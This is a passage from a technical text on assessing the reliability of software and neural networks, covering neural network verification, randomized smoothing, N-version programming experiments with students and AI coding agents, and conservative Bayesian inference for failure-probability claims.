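In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no practical problem that was small and well understood enough for proof to give nearly complete assurance. Researchers have since proved that a compiler and a small operating-system kernel match their specifications. Such proofs rule out a large class of coding faults, but a mistaken requirement like the one at Warsaw would remain even after a perfect proof.

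### Proving properties of neural networks

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can prove statements about it. Useful statements are hard to find because nobody can define formally which images show a pedestrian. Engineers usually choose a region of inputs and try to prove that the output stays acceptable throughout it. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of one photograph in which no colour value changes by more than 2 of its 255 steps.

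The basic technique calculates bounds layer by layer. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1. One neuron computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is 2x − x, which always lies between 0 and 1. If a program tracks only the range of each neuron, it has 0 to 2 for one and 0 to 1 for the other, so its bounds on the output are −1 and 2. These are correct but too loose to prove that the output never drops below −0.5. If the program splits the input range in half, the bounds become −0.5 to 1 for the lower half and 0 to 1.5 for the upper half, which proves the claim. Verification tools use tighter bounds than these, but they also split difficult problems into pieces, and the number of pieces can double with each split.

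Teams compare their neural network verification tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 problems included 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying some of these networks' properties originally took days, and the 2026 tools had 116 seconds for each property.

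The smallest network in the competition had about 100 parameters (the numbers set by training), and the largest had 138 million. A network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers, because some problems for the largest network let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers, which are related to modern language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly.

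Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no permitted change to the image alters the classification. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make such proofs easier, which they describe as state of the art. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds per image and was run on 10,000 images for each network. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

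| Images and largest change per colour value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified | Tool ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
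| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The figures depend on the tool as well as the network, so the first two rows do not settle whether the standard network or the wide one is more robust. The standard network looks more robust in those rows, but if every image on which the tool ran out of time were robust, the standard network would reach 72.6 percent and the wide one 74.6 percent.

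Verification tools are also software and can contain faults. In one competition between them, the organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, and they included 100 artificial problems with known answers to catch mistakes. The tool in second place was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that when a counterexample is close to the boundary of a property, the result of checking it can depend on the software that runs the network.

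### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee for networks too large to analyse layer by layer. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image's pixel values barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can change the vote only slightly.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has a probability of at least p > ½, the answer cannot change within a distance

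R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the colour values.

Developers have to estimate p by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. The formula for failure-free tests gives p > 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and so a certified radius of about 0.62. If 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would grow only to about 0.95. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of 0.62 spread evenly across them would alter each by less than half a step on the 255-step colour scale.

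Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported a certified accuracy of 49 percent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The guarantee applies to the network's majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, not to a single answer from the original network. A car that processed ten images a second would have to run the network 10,000 times a second to get 1,000 votes per image.

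### Why robustness is not reliability

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) covers everything a system meets in use, whereas a certificate covers only a small region around one test image. The certificates will almost never apply to a new image from a car's camera, because it would have to be within two steps of a test image in every colour value.

If the test images come from the operational profile, certified accuracy can still support a statistical estimate of how often the network will be right on both a new image and every slightly altered version of it. That matters if someone may tamper with the input. Without an attacker, ordinary accuracy on the same images is a more direct measure of how often the network will be wrong. Certified and ordinary accuracy can move in opposite directions. The standard-width network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps misclassified 43 percent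 of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16 percent for the one trained for 2 steps.

Changes in real use are usually far larger than the certified ones. One set of competition problems for a robot's camera covers movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The National Academies committee describes medical models that lost accuracy on scans from a different make of machine, and racing drones that beat a human champion until someone slightly altered the track. A certificate for tiny changes to individual pixels does not cover either case.

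For text, even which region to verify is uncertain. One competition benchmark concerns software that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's developers rewrote each question in several ways, used a language model to turn these versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The tools then tried to prove that a small network classified every point in the box correctly. A new wording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

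Proof is much more valuable when it covers everything the component can encounter. Another benchmark contains safety checks for controllers whose state consists of two to six numbers, such as position and speed, and requires proof for every state within fixed limits. An engineer who completes such a proof does not need to know how often each state occurs. The result depends on whether the equations in the proof describe the real machine and whether the machine stays within the limits.

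### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds limit a network's average error over a whole distribution of inputs, which is closer to what a reliability claim needs. They apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q, which the developer chooses after training. The developer must also choose a reference distribution P before seeing the training data. If the randomised network makes no errors on n training examples, its true error rate R satisfies

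−ln(1 − R) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples. KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q away from P, so a network that had to change a great deal to fit its data gets a weaker guarantee.

If there are 60,000 training examples, δ is 0.05 and KL(Q‖P) is 5,000, the error rate is below about 8 percent. If the developer instead tested the network on 60,000 new examples and found no errors, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 0.005 percent with the same confidence, a limit about 1,600 times lower.

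A PAC-Bayes bound needs no separate test data, and it can help to explain why a network that fits its training examples also works on others. But it requires the training examples to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future inputs, so it relies on the same kind of assumptions as statistical testing. A developer who can collect enough new labelled examples from the operational profile will usually get a much tighter bound by testing on them.

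## Redundant components and the assumption of independent failure

When engineers cannot show that one program is reliable enough, they can build several and combine them. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. The programs receive the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority's answer.

Butler and Finelli worked out what three versions would achieve if each failed on one run in a million. The voted system fails when at least two versions fail on the same run. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the probability of that is

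3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

or about 3 × 10⁻¹² when p is 10⁻⁶. Testers could support the figure for each version with about three million failure-free runs, at 95 percent confidence. Testing the voted system directly for 3 × 10⁻¹² would take a trillion.

Nearly all of this gain comes from the assumption of independence. Without it, the probability that the voted system fails could be anywhere between zero and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the same three versions. The upper limit follows from the fact that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. At one run a second, that limit is about one failure in 190 hours, compared with about one in 90 million hours under independence.

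Testing is unlikely to reveal that the assumption of independence is false. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Independence implies a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for the voted system, but suppose coincident failures actually occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92 percent chance of seeing no coincident failures, and might conclude that the versions were independent, even though the system would fail over 300 times as often as claimed. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute independence when coincident failures are common enough to count, but can't establish it for ultra-high reliability.

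### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known refutation of the independence assumption. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

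Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, recalculates the number expected under independent failure as about 127. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent level, and the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected count.

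Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two California programs also failed on all 71. A system that took a majority vote of those three would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone. Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees.

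Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked without a rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study of six flight-control programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

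In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. The flight-control study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than expected by chance. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence. The excess of coincident failures might well differ in size for professional teams working on larger programs, but the critics had no data to show that it would disappear.

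Another objection was that a voter gives a wrong answer only if a majority makes the same mistake. If the wrong answers differ, the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when it needs to has failed. Whether giving no answer counts as a failure depends on the application. Swedish railways used two programs that turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed, which is safe for a train, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe response.

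Voting reduced failures in the experiment. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, an average group of three would have failed on about one input in a million.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Consider everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on demand x. A difficult demand has a high θ. With p(x) again the chance that the next demand is x, a randomly chosen program fails with probability

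P(one fails) = Σ p(x) · θ(x) = mean of θ

Two programs chosen separately both fail on a particular demand x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = Σ p(x) · θ(x)² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability that both components fail on a demand would be the square of the mean difficulty. The actual probability is higher by the variance of difficulty across demands, which is zero only if every demand is equally difficult.

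Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard and 5 percent of programs fail on each of them, while only 0.05 percent of programs fail on each easy demand. The average pfd is then about 0.001, and half of all failures occur on hard demands. Independence would give a probability of 10⁻⁶ that two programs both fail. The true figure is

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 25 times higher. The reason is that a failure of the first program is a clue that the demand is hard. The chance that the second program also fails therefore rises from 0.1 percent to about 2.5 percent.

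This is an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Voting can increase failures on demands that most programmers get wrong. If 60 percent of programs fail on a demand, a vote among three fails on it about 65 percent of the time, and adding more versions raises that rate further.

### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For methods A and B, the formula becomes

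P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) · (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* by extending a model of redundant hardware.

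Suppose method B in the previous example has its own 1 percent of hard demands, all easy for method A. Each program still has a pfd of about 0.001, but the probability that both fail drops to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, a quarter below the figure for independence. To claim this in an assurance case, developers would need to know which demands are hard for each method, and they rarely do. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability but no agreement on how much. They considered it hard to determine the reliability of any particular diverse system.

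### Programs written by AI agents

Coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using the original specification. The study paired each of 23 language models, run through five agent systems, with each of three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

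| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average per program | 702 | 387 |
| Average without the worst program | 358 | 173 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average for three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

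The agents' programs were better individually than the students', but voting helped them less. Voting cut the students' average failure count by a factor of about 18 and the agents' by a factor of 3. In each experiment, one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and voting easily masks a single bad program. Without the bad program, the agents' average was 173 failures, not much above the 131 with voting.

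Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence yet that the technique is useful, and point out that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But in 10,296 of those groups, at least two of the three programs had never failed on their own, so the vote could not fail. Of the other 7,000 groups, only 22 percent never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, and none failed more than 419 times, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs.

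The main cause was one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points are almost in a straight line, the circle through them is very large. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' models.

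Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are difficult or ambiguous. Ambiguity explains some of the rarer failures, which concern angles very close to a threshold. The circle mistake looks more like the students' errors, because the requirement has a definite answer. The specification has also been public since 1986, so the models may have been trained on it or on other people's solutions.

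### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's formula also applies to learned components if θ(x) is the share of networks trained for a task that fail on x. In the taxiway example, low sun hid the No Entry sign from the camera on one approach in 1,000. Every network that relies on that camera fails there, so θ is 1, and adding networks cannot bring the rate of missed signs below one in 1,000. A stored map of the signs combined with satellite positioning would also fail sometimes, but probably on different approaches, and by Littlewood and Miller's result that difference lowers the chance of both systems failing together.

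Training different networks does not ensure that they make different errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image-recognition networks with different architectures made very similar errors, while the overlap between their errors and people's was little above chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing the models in a voting system with better ones should reduce the number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may therefore get through the vote.

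Knight and Leveson warned that the common testing practice of accepting an output as correct whenever two versions agree hides the faults those versions share. The same problem arises when language models grade other models' answers.

Learned components usually fail often enough for testers to count joint failures, which is an advantage over flight-control software. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 percent of pedestrians in 100,000 independent test scenes drawn from the operational profile. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in about 10 scenes. If the testers instead count 200 such scenes, the joint miss rate is about 0.2 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percent of that figure. Because the testers have measured this rate directly, they no longer need to assume independence.

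### A simple channel that may be fault-free

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood explain how Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Channel A performs the whole task and is too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Channel B performs only the functions that safety requires, and is simple enough that it may never fail. Either channel can keep the system safe on its own, so the system fails only when both fail on the same demand.

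The assessor estimates a pfd for channel A but a different quantity for channel B, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. Support for that estimate comes mainly from proof and analysis. Since only an imperfect channel can fail,

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = (pfd of A) × P(B is imperfect)

If component A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ and component B has a 10⁻² chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. At 99 percent confidence, supporting the figure for A takes about 4,600 failure-free tests, while testing the system directly for 10⁻⁵ would take about 460,000.

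Two pfds cannot be multiplied like this, because the demands that are hard for one channel may also be hard for the other. B, however, is either perfect or imperfect once its developers finish it, and this does not change from one demand to the next. The bound is also cautious, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A fails.

The multiplication is valid for known values of the two numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them. Those beliefs also have to be independent, so that learning that A is worse than expected would not make the assessor more doubtful about B. A shared specification can easily break this condition. Suppose an assessor sees a 0.5 percent chance that the specification is wrong in a way that affects both channels. In that case A would have a pfd of 0.1 and B would certainly be imperfect. Otherwise A's pfd is 0.0005 and B has a 0.5 percent chance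 of being imperfect. The averages are still about 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the bound becomes

0.005 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.0005 × 0.005 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴

which is 50 times higher than the simple product. Almost all of it comes from the shared specification. An assessor who suspects a common weakness should therefore calculate its contribution separately, as this sum does, and multiply only what remains.

Burns and Littlewood argue that beliefs about the two channels can be independent for one type of failure, missed deadlines in control software. In their design, each channel has its own hardware. Engineers measure channel A's running times but calculate channel B's from models of its code and processor. They don't cover the case where the deadlines themselves are wrong, because both channels would share that mistake.

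A learned component suits the role of channel A, but it is harder to find a channel B that can act on its own and might be perfect. SMIRK's check against its training data does not qualify, because it is itself a trained model and can only prevent braking. A few lines of code that brake whenever radar detects an object close ahead might contain no faults, but the channel is still imperfect if the radar sometimes misses a person. A better candidate is a switch that cuts the power to a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its fenced cell.

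The bound also covers only one kind of failure. If either channel can apply the brakes, the car misses a pedestrian only when both fail, but it brakes unnecessarily when either raises a false alarm. The rate of unnecessary braking can therefore be as high as the sum of the two channels' false-alarm rates.

In return, the design gives some protection against changes in use. A new operational profile can raise a learned component's pfd by any amount, but a channel with no faults does not fail under any profile within its specified conditions. In the example with 10⁻³ and 10⁻², even if channel A began to fail on every demand, the system's pfd would be at most 10⁻², provided the assessor was right about B.

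## Combining test results with earlier evidence

The two-channel argument relied on a 1 percent chance that channel B was imperfect, a figure that comes mostly from proof and analysis. Many assurance cases likewise contain both an earlier belief about the system and later test results, which assessors have sometimes combined informally. The software protection system at Sizewell B originally had to achieve a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but this requirement was eventually relaxed to 10⁻³. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original figure. Some people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as certain. It was unclear how confident they had to be in 10⁻⁴ for this to be safe.

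Bayes' theorem is a formal way to combine test results with earlier evidence. Before testing, the assessor states a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every range of values the probability of failure on demand (pfd) might have. The assessor then uses the test results to update the prior to a posterior distribution. The assessor's confidence in a claim is the posterior probability that the claim is true.

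### Beliefs the assessor does not hold

An expert who has studied a system might say, "I am 90 percent sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵." Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give even one or two such statements, and a full prior amounts to infinitely many. Analysts usually complete the prior with a mathematically convenient curve that agrees with the expert's statement. The curve also determines how the other 10 percent of the probability is spread over values above 10⁻⁵, which the expert did not specify.

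Suppose two analysts are each 90 percent confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁴. The first assigns the remaining 10 percent to a pfd of 0.01, and the second assigns it to a pfd just above 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the first analyst's doubt about the claim falls to about one in 200,000, because a system with a pfd of 0.01 would almost certainly have failed by then. The second analyst's doubt falls only from 10 to 9.2 percent, because a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests.

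The shape of the prior matters less when there are many failures. A hundred failures in a million demands point to a pfd near 10⁻⁴ under almost any smooth prior. A failure-free record only makes high values unlikely. For instance, 10,000 demands without a failure barely distinguish a pfd of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁸. Safety-critical systems should produce few failures or none, so the invented part of the prior has the most influence on the estimates for these systems.

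A uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has the same problem. Like Littlewood and Strigini's prior for failure rates, it heavily favours bad systems, giving a pfd below 10⁻⁴ only one chance in 10,000.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from the few prior beliefs an assessor can defend and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them and the data. Bishop and colleagues introduced it for systems that had not failed in testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to records that include failures and applied it to automated vehicles.

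Let X be the unknown pfd. The assessor states two beliefs:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1

Here ε is the engineering goal, the level the developers tried to reach, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before testing, that they reached it. The floor, p_l, is a lower bound on X. A car has such a floor because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is. The assessor then sees k failures in n independent demands and wants to claim that X is at most p, a looser limit than ε.

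Infinitely many priors satisfy the two beliefs. Zhao and colleagues proved that the one giving the least confidence in the claim has only two points. It puts probability θ at a value x₁ between the floor and ε, and the remaining 1 − θ at a value x₃ above p. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

θ · x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θ · x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ) · x₃ᵏ(1 − x₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The proof first replaces the probability spread over each range of X with a single point at which the test record is equally likely. Any probability between ε and p would support the claim, but nothing the assessor said requires any to be there, so the worst prior has none. Its two remaining points are x₁, the value no higher than ε that makes the record least likely, and x₃, the value above p that makes it most likely. If there are no failures, x₁ is ε and x₃ is just above p.

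### A worked example

An assessor is 90 percent sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁵, and certain that it is not below 10⁻⁶. The assessor wants to be 99 percent confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴.

The calculation is easiest in odds. Before testing, the odds are 9 to 1, and 99 percent confidence means odds of 99 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by 11. Each failure-free demand multiplies them by (1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻⁴), or about 1.00009. The number of demands is therefore

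n = ln 11 / ln[(1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻⁴)] ≈ 2.398 / 0.00009 ≈ 26,600

compared with about 46,000 under the classical formula.

Now suppose that the system fails once. The worst x₁ moves down to the floor of 10⁻⁶, because a system that good is the least likely to have failed. The failure is 100 times more likely at a pfd of 10⁻⁴ than at 10⁻⁶, so it cuts the odds from 9 to 0.09. The successful demands now have to multiply the odds by 1,100:

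n − 1 = ln 1,100 / ln[(1 − 10⁻⁶)/(1 − 10⁻⁴)] ≈ 7.003 / 0.000099 ≈ 70,700

With one failure, the classical rule requires about 66,400 demands. A single failure therefore adds about 44,000 demands under CBI and 20,000 under the classical rule. Developers face a real risk of such a failure, because even a system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵ has a 23 percent chance of failing at least once in 26,600 demands.

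The floor matters only once a failure occurs. With a floor of 10⁻⁷, the assessor would need about 93,100 demands after one failure. Without a floor, no number of demands would be enough, because the 90 percent could rest entirely on the possibility that the system has no faults, which the failure rules out.

The result also depends on θ:

| Prior confidence θ that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ | Demands with no failures | Demands with one failure |
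|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75,500 | 115,100 |
| 0.5 | 51,100 | 92,900 |
| 0.9 | 26,600 | 70,700 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 46,500 |
| Classical rule, no prior | 46,000 | 66,400 |

If no tests fail, CBI needs fewer tests than the classical rule only when θ is above about 0.61. This comparison is rough because the last row uses confidence in the classical sense.

### Claims tighter than the engineering goal

Suppose the same assessor wants to claim a pfd of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶. The stated belief, that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ with 90 percent probability, allows all of that 90 percent to lie at exactly 10⁻⁵. The new claim would then have a probability of zero before testing, and Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability of zero, so no amount of testing can support a bound below ε (here 10⁻⁵).

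Claims only slightly looser than ε are possible but require many tests. To claim 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at 99 percent confidence, this assessor would need about 2.4 million failure-free demands, nearly six times the classical number, because the tests have to distinguish a system at 10⁻⁵ from one that is only 10 percent worse.

Bishop and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, because most people would take a very long failure-free record as evidence of a very low pfd, whatever they had said beforehand. In response, they also ask the expert for the probability that the system has no faults. They thought experts could defend this more easily than a probability for some tiny pfd, by pointing to simple functions, a simple design and formal verification. If the assessor in the example dropped the floor and could justify a 50 percent chance of no faults, about 4.4 million failure-free demands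 would support a claim of 10⁻⁶ at 99 percent confidence.

### What the method does to vehicle mileage

The classical rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle is as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues recalculated this figure using CBI, assuming that the developer aimed to make the vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent sure before road testing that the developer has reached this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is only 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

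The lower figure depends more on the prior than on the driving. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so 69 million miles only slightly more than double them. Anyone who does not already think the car is probably 100 times safer than a human driver has no reason to accept the lower figure.

Deaths during testing greatly increase the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues considered the claim that a fleet's death rate is 20 percent better than the human rate, after 43 deaths in testing. Supporting it takes 78.9 billion miles under CBI and 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. They also give a classical figure of 4.97 billion, but that supports only the weaker claim that the fleet matches human drivers. Most of the difference between CBI and the uniform prior comes from the floor, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile for illustration. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹¹ would cut the CBI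 figure to about 33.5 billion. They suggest estimating the floor from records of accidents caused by hardware, which is worth doing carefully for a fleet that has already had deaths.

Vehicles with looser requirements, such as some farm and factory vehicles, need far fewer test miles. To claim at most one failure per 1,000 miles with 95 percent confidence, an assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the rate is at most one per 10,000 miles needs about 830 failure-free miles. The classical rule requires about 3,000.

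### A different question has a different worst case

The two-point prior in the worked example is the worst case for confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁴, but not for other questions, such as how likely the next demand is to fail. After 1,000 failure-free demands, that prior gives a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ that the next demand fails. Placing the assessor's 10 percent doubt at a pfd of about 10⁻³ instead raises the probability to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. A system with that pfd has a fair chance of passing 1,000 tests, but the pfd is high enough to make later failures more likely. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for another question always errs towards optimism.

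The Sizewell argument depends on this second question, because a plant's safety case needs a single figure for the protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Bishop and colleagues showed that, without any tests, an expert has to be 99.91 percent sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ to treat 10⁻³ as the true figure, because there is a 0.09 percent chance that the pfd is higher, and it could then be as high as 1. Even a few tests greatly reduce the pfd that an expert has to assume. An expert who is 99 percent sure that the pfd is below 5 × 10⁻⁴ has to assume about 0.0105 before testing, but only 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands.

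Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for the probability of surviving a given number of future demands. In one comparison, they wanted a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 46 demands. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to reach that target. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of pfd: below 10⁻⁶, above a second cut-off, and between the two. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on the second cut-off.

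The nearly tenfold gap shows how much of the first result came from the exact shape of the curve. The gap would probably be smaller for most real assessors, because the uniform prior is so pessimistic that almost all of its probability lies in the top range, where the three facts constrain the curve least.

### When tests may not be independent

The calculations so far assume that one test result does not affect the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this assumption. Its model has two unknowns, the pfd and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, both failures and successes come in clusters.

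In the extreme case λ is 1, and every result repeats the first. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99 percent chance of passing any number of tests. A test campaign could behave in much this way if the tests all happened to be easy, or if the test oracle did not report failures. Salako and Zhao proved that if the assessor gives any probability to such positive correlation, worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate, though in their examples it first rose to a peak. Belief in the opposite pattern, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made no noticeable difference.

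That proof required a full prior for the pfd. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended the result to assessors who can state only θ and ε. If φ is the prior probability of positive correlation, and φ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence after n failure-free demands is very nearly

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)]

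The last term does not shrink as n grows. The table shows the results of this formula for the worked example, with a 1 percent chance of positive correlation.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 26,600 | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| 44,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 230,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

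Confidence peaks at about 98.1 percent, below the 99 percent target, and returns to its initial value by 230,000 failure-free demands. It falls because a run that long without a failure is unlikely under the assessor's favourable explanation. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has only a 10 percent chance of completing it, while a worse system with perfectly correlated results would almost certainly do so.

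Testing is futile from the start if φ is at least 1 − θ, which is 10 percent here. All the assessor's doubt about the claim could then rest on the possibility that the system's test results are perfectly correlated, and failure-free tests cannot reduce that doubt. Even a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software passed 100,000 tests, and the assessor could be 99 percent confident of a pfd below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the tests were independent. A 0.35 percent prior belief in positive correlation raised that limit more than 2,000-fold, to 0.1.

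The possibility of a fault-free system helps here too, because such a system would pass every test. If the 90 percent belief in the worked example were that the system has no faults, confidence would keep rising with failure-free tests but level off at 98.9 percent, because further successes cannot show whether the system is perfect or the test results are perfectly correlated.

### Why a failure can raise confidence

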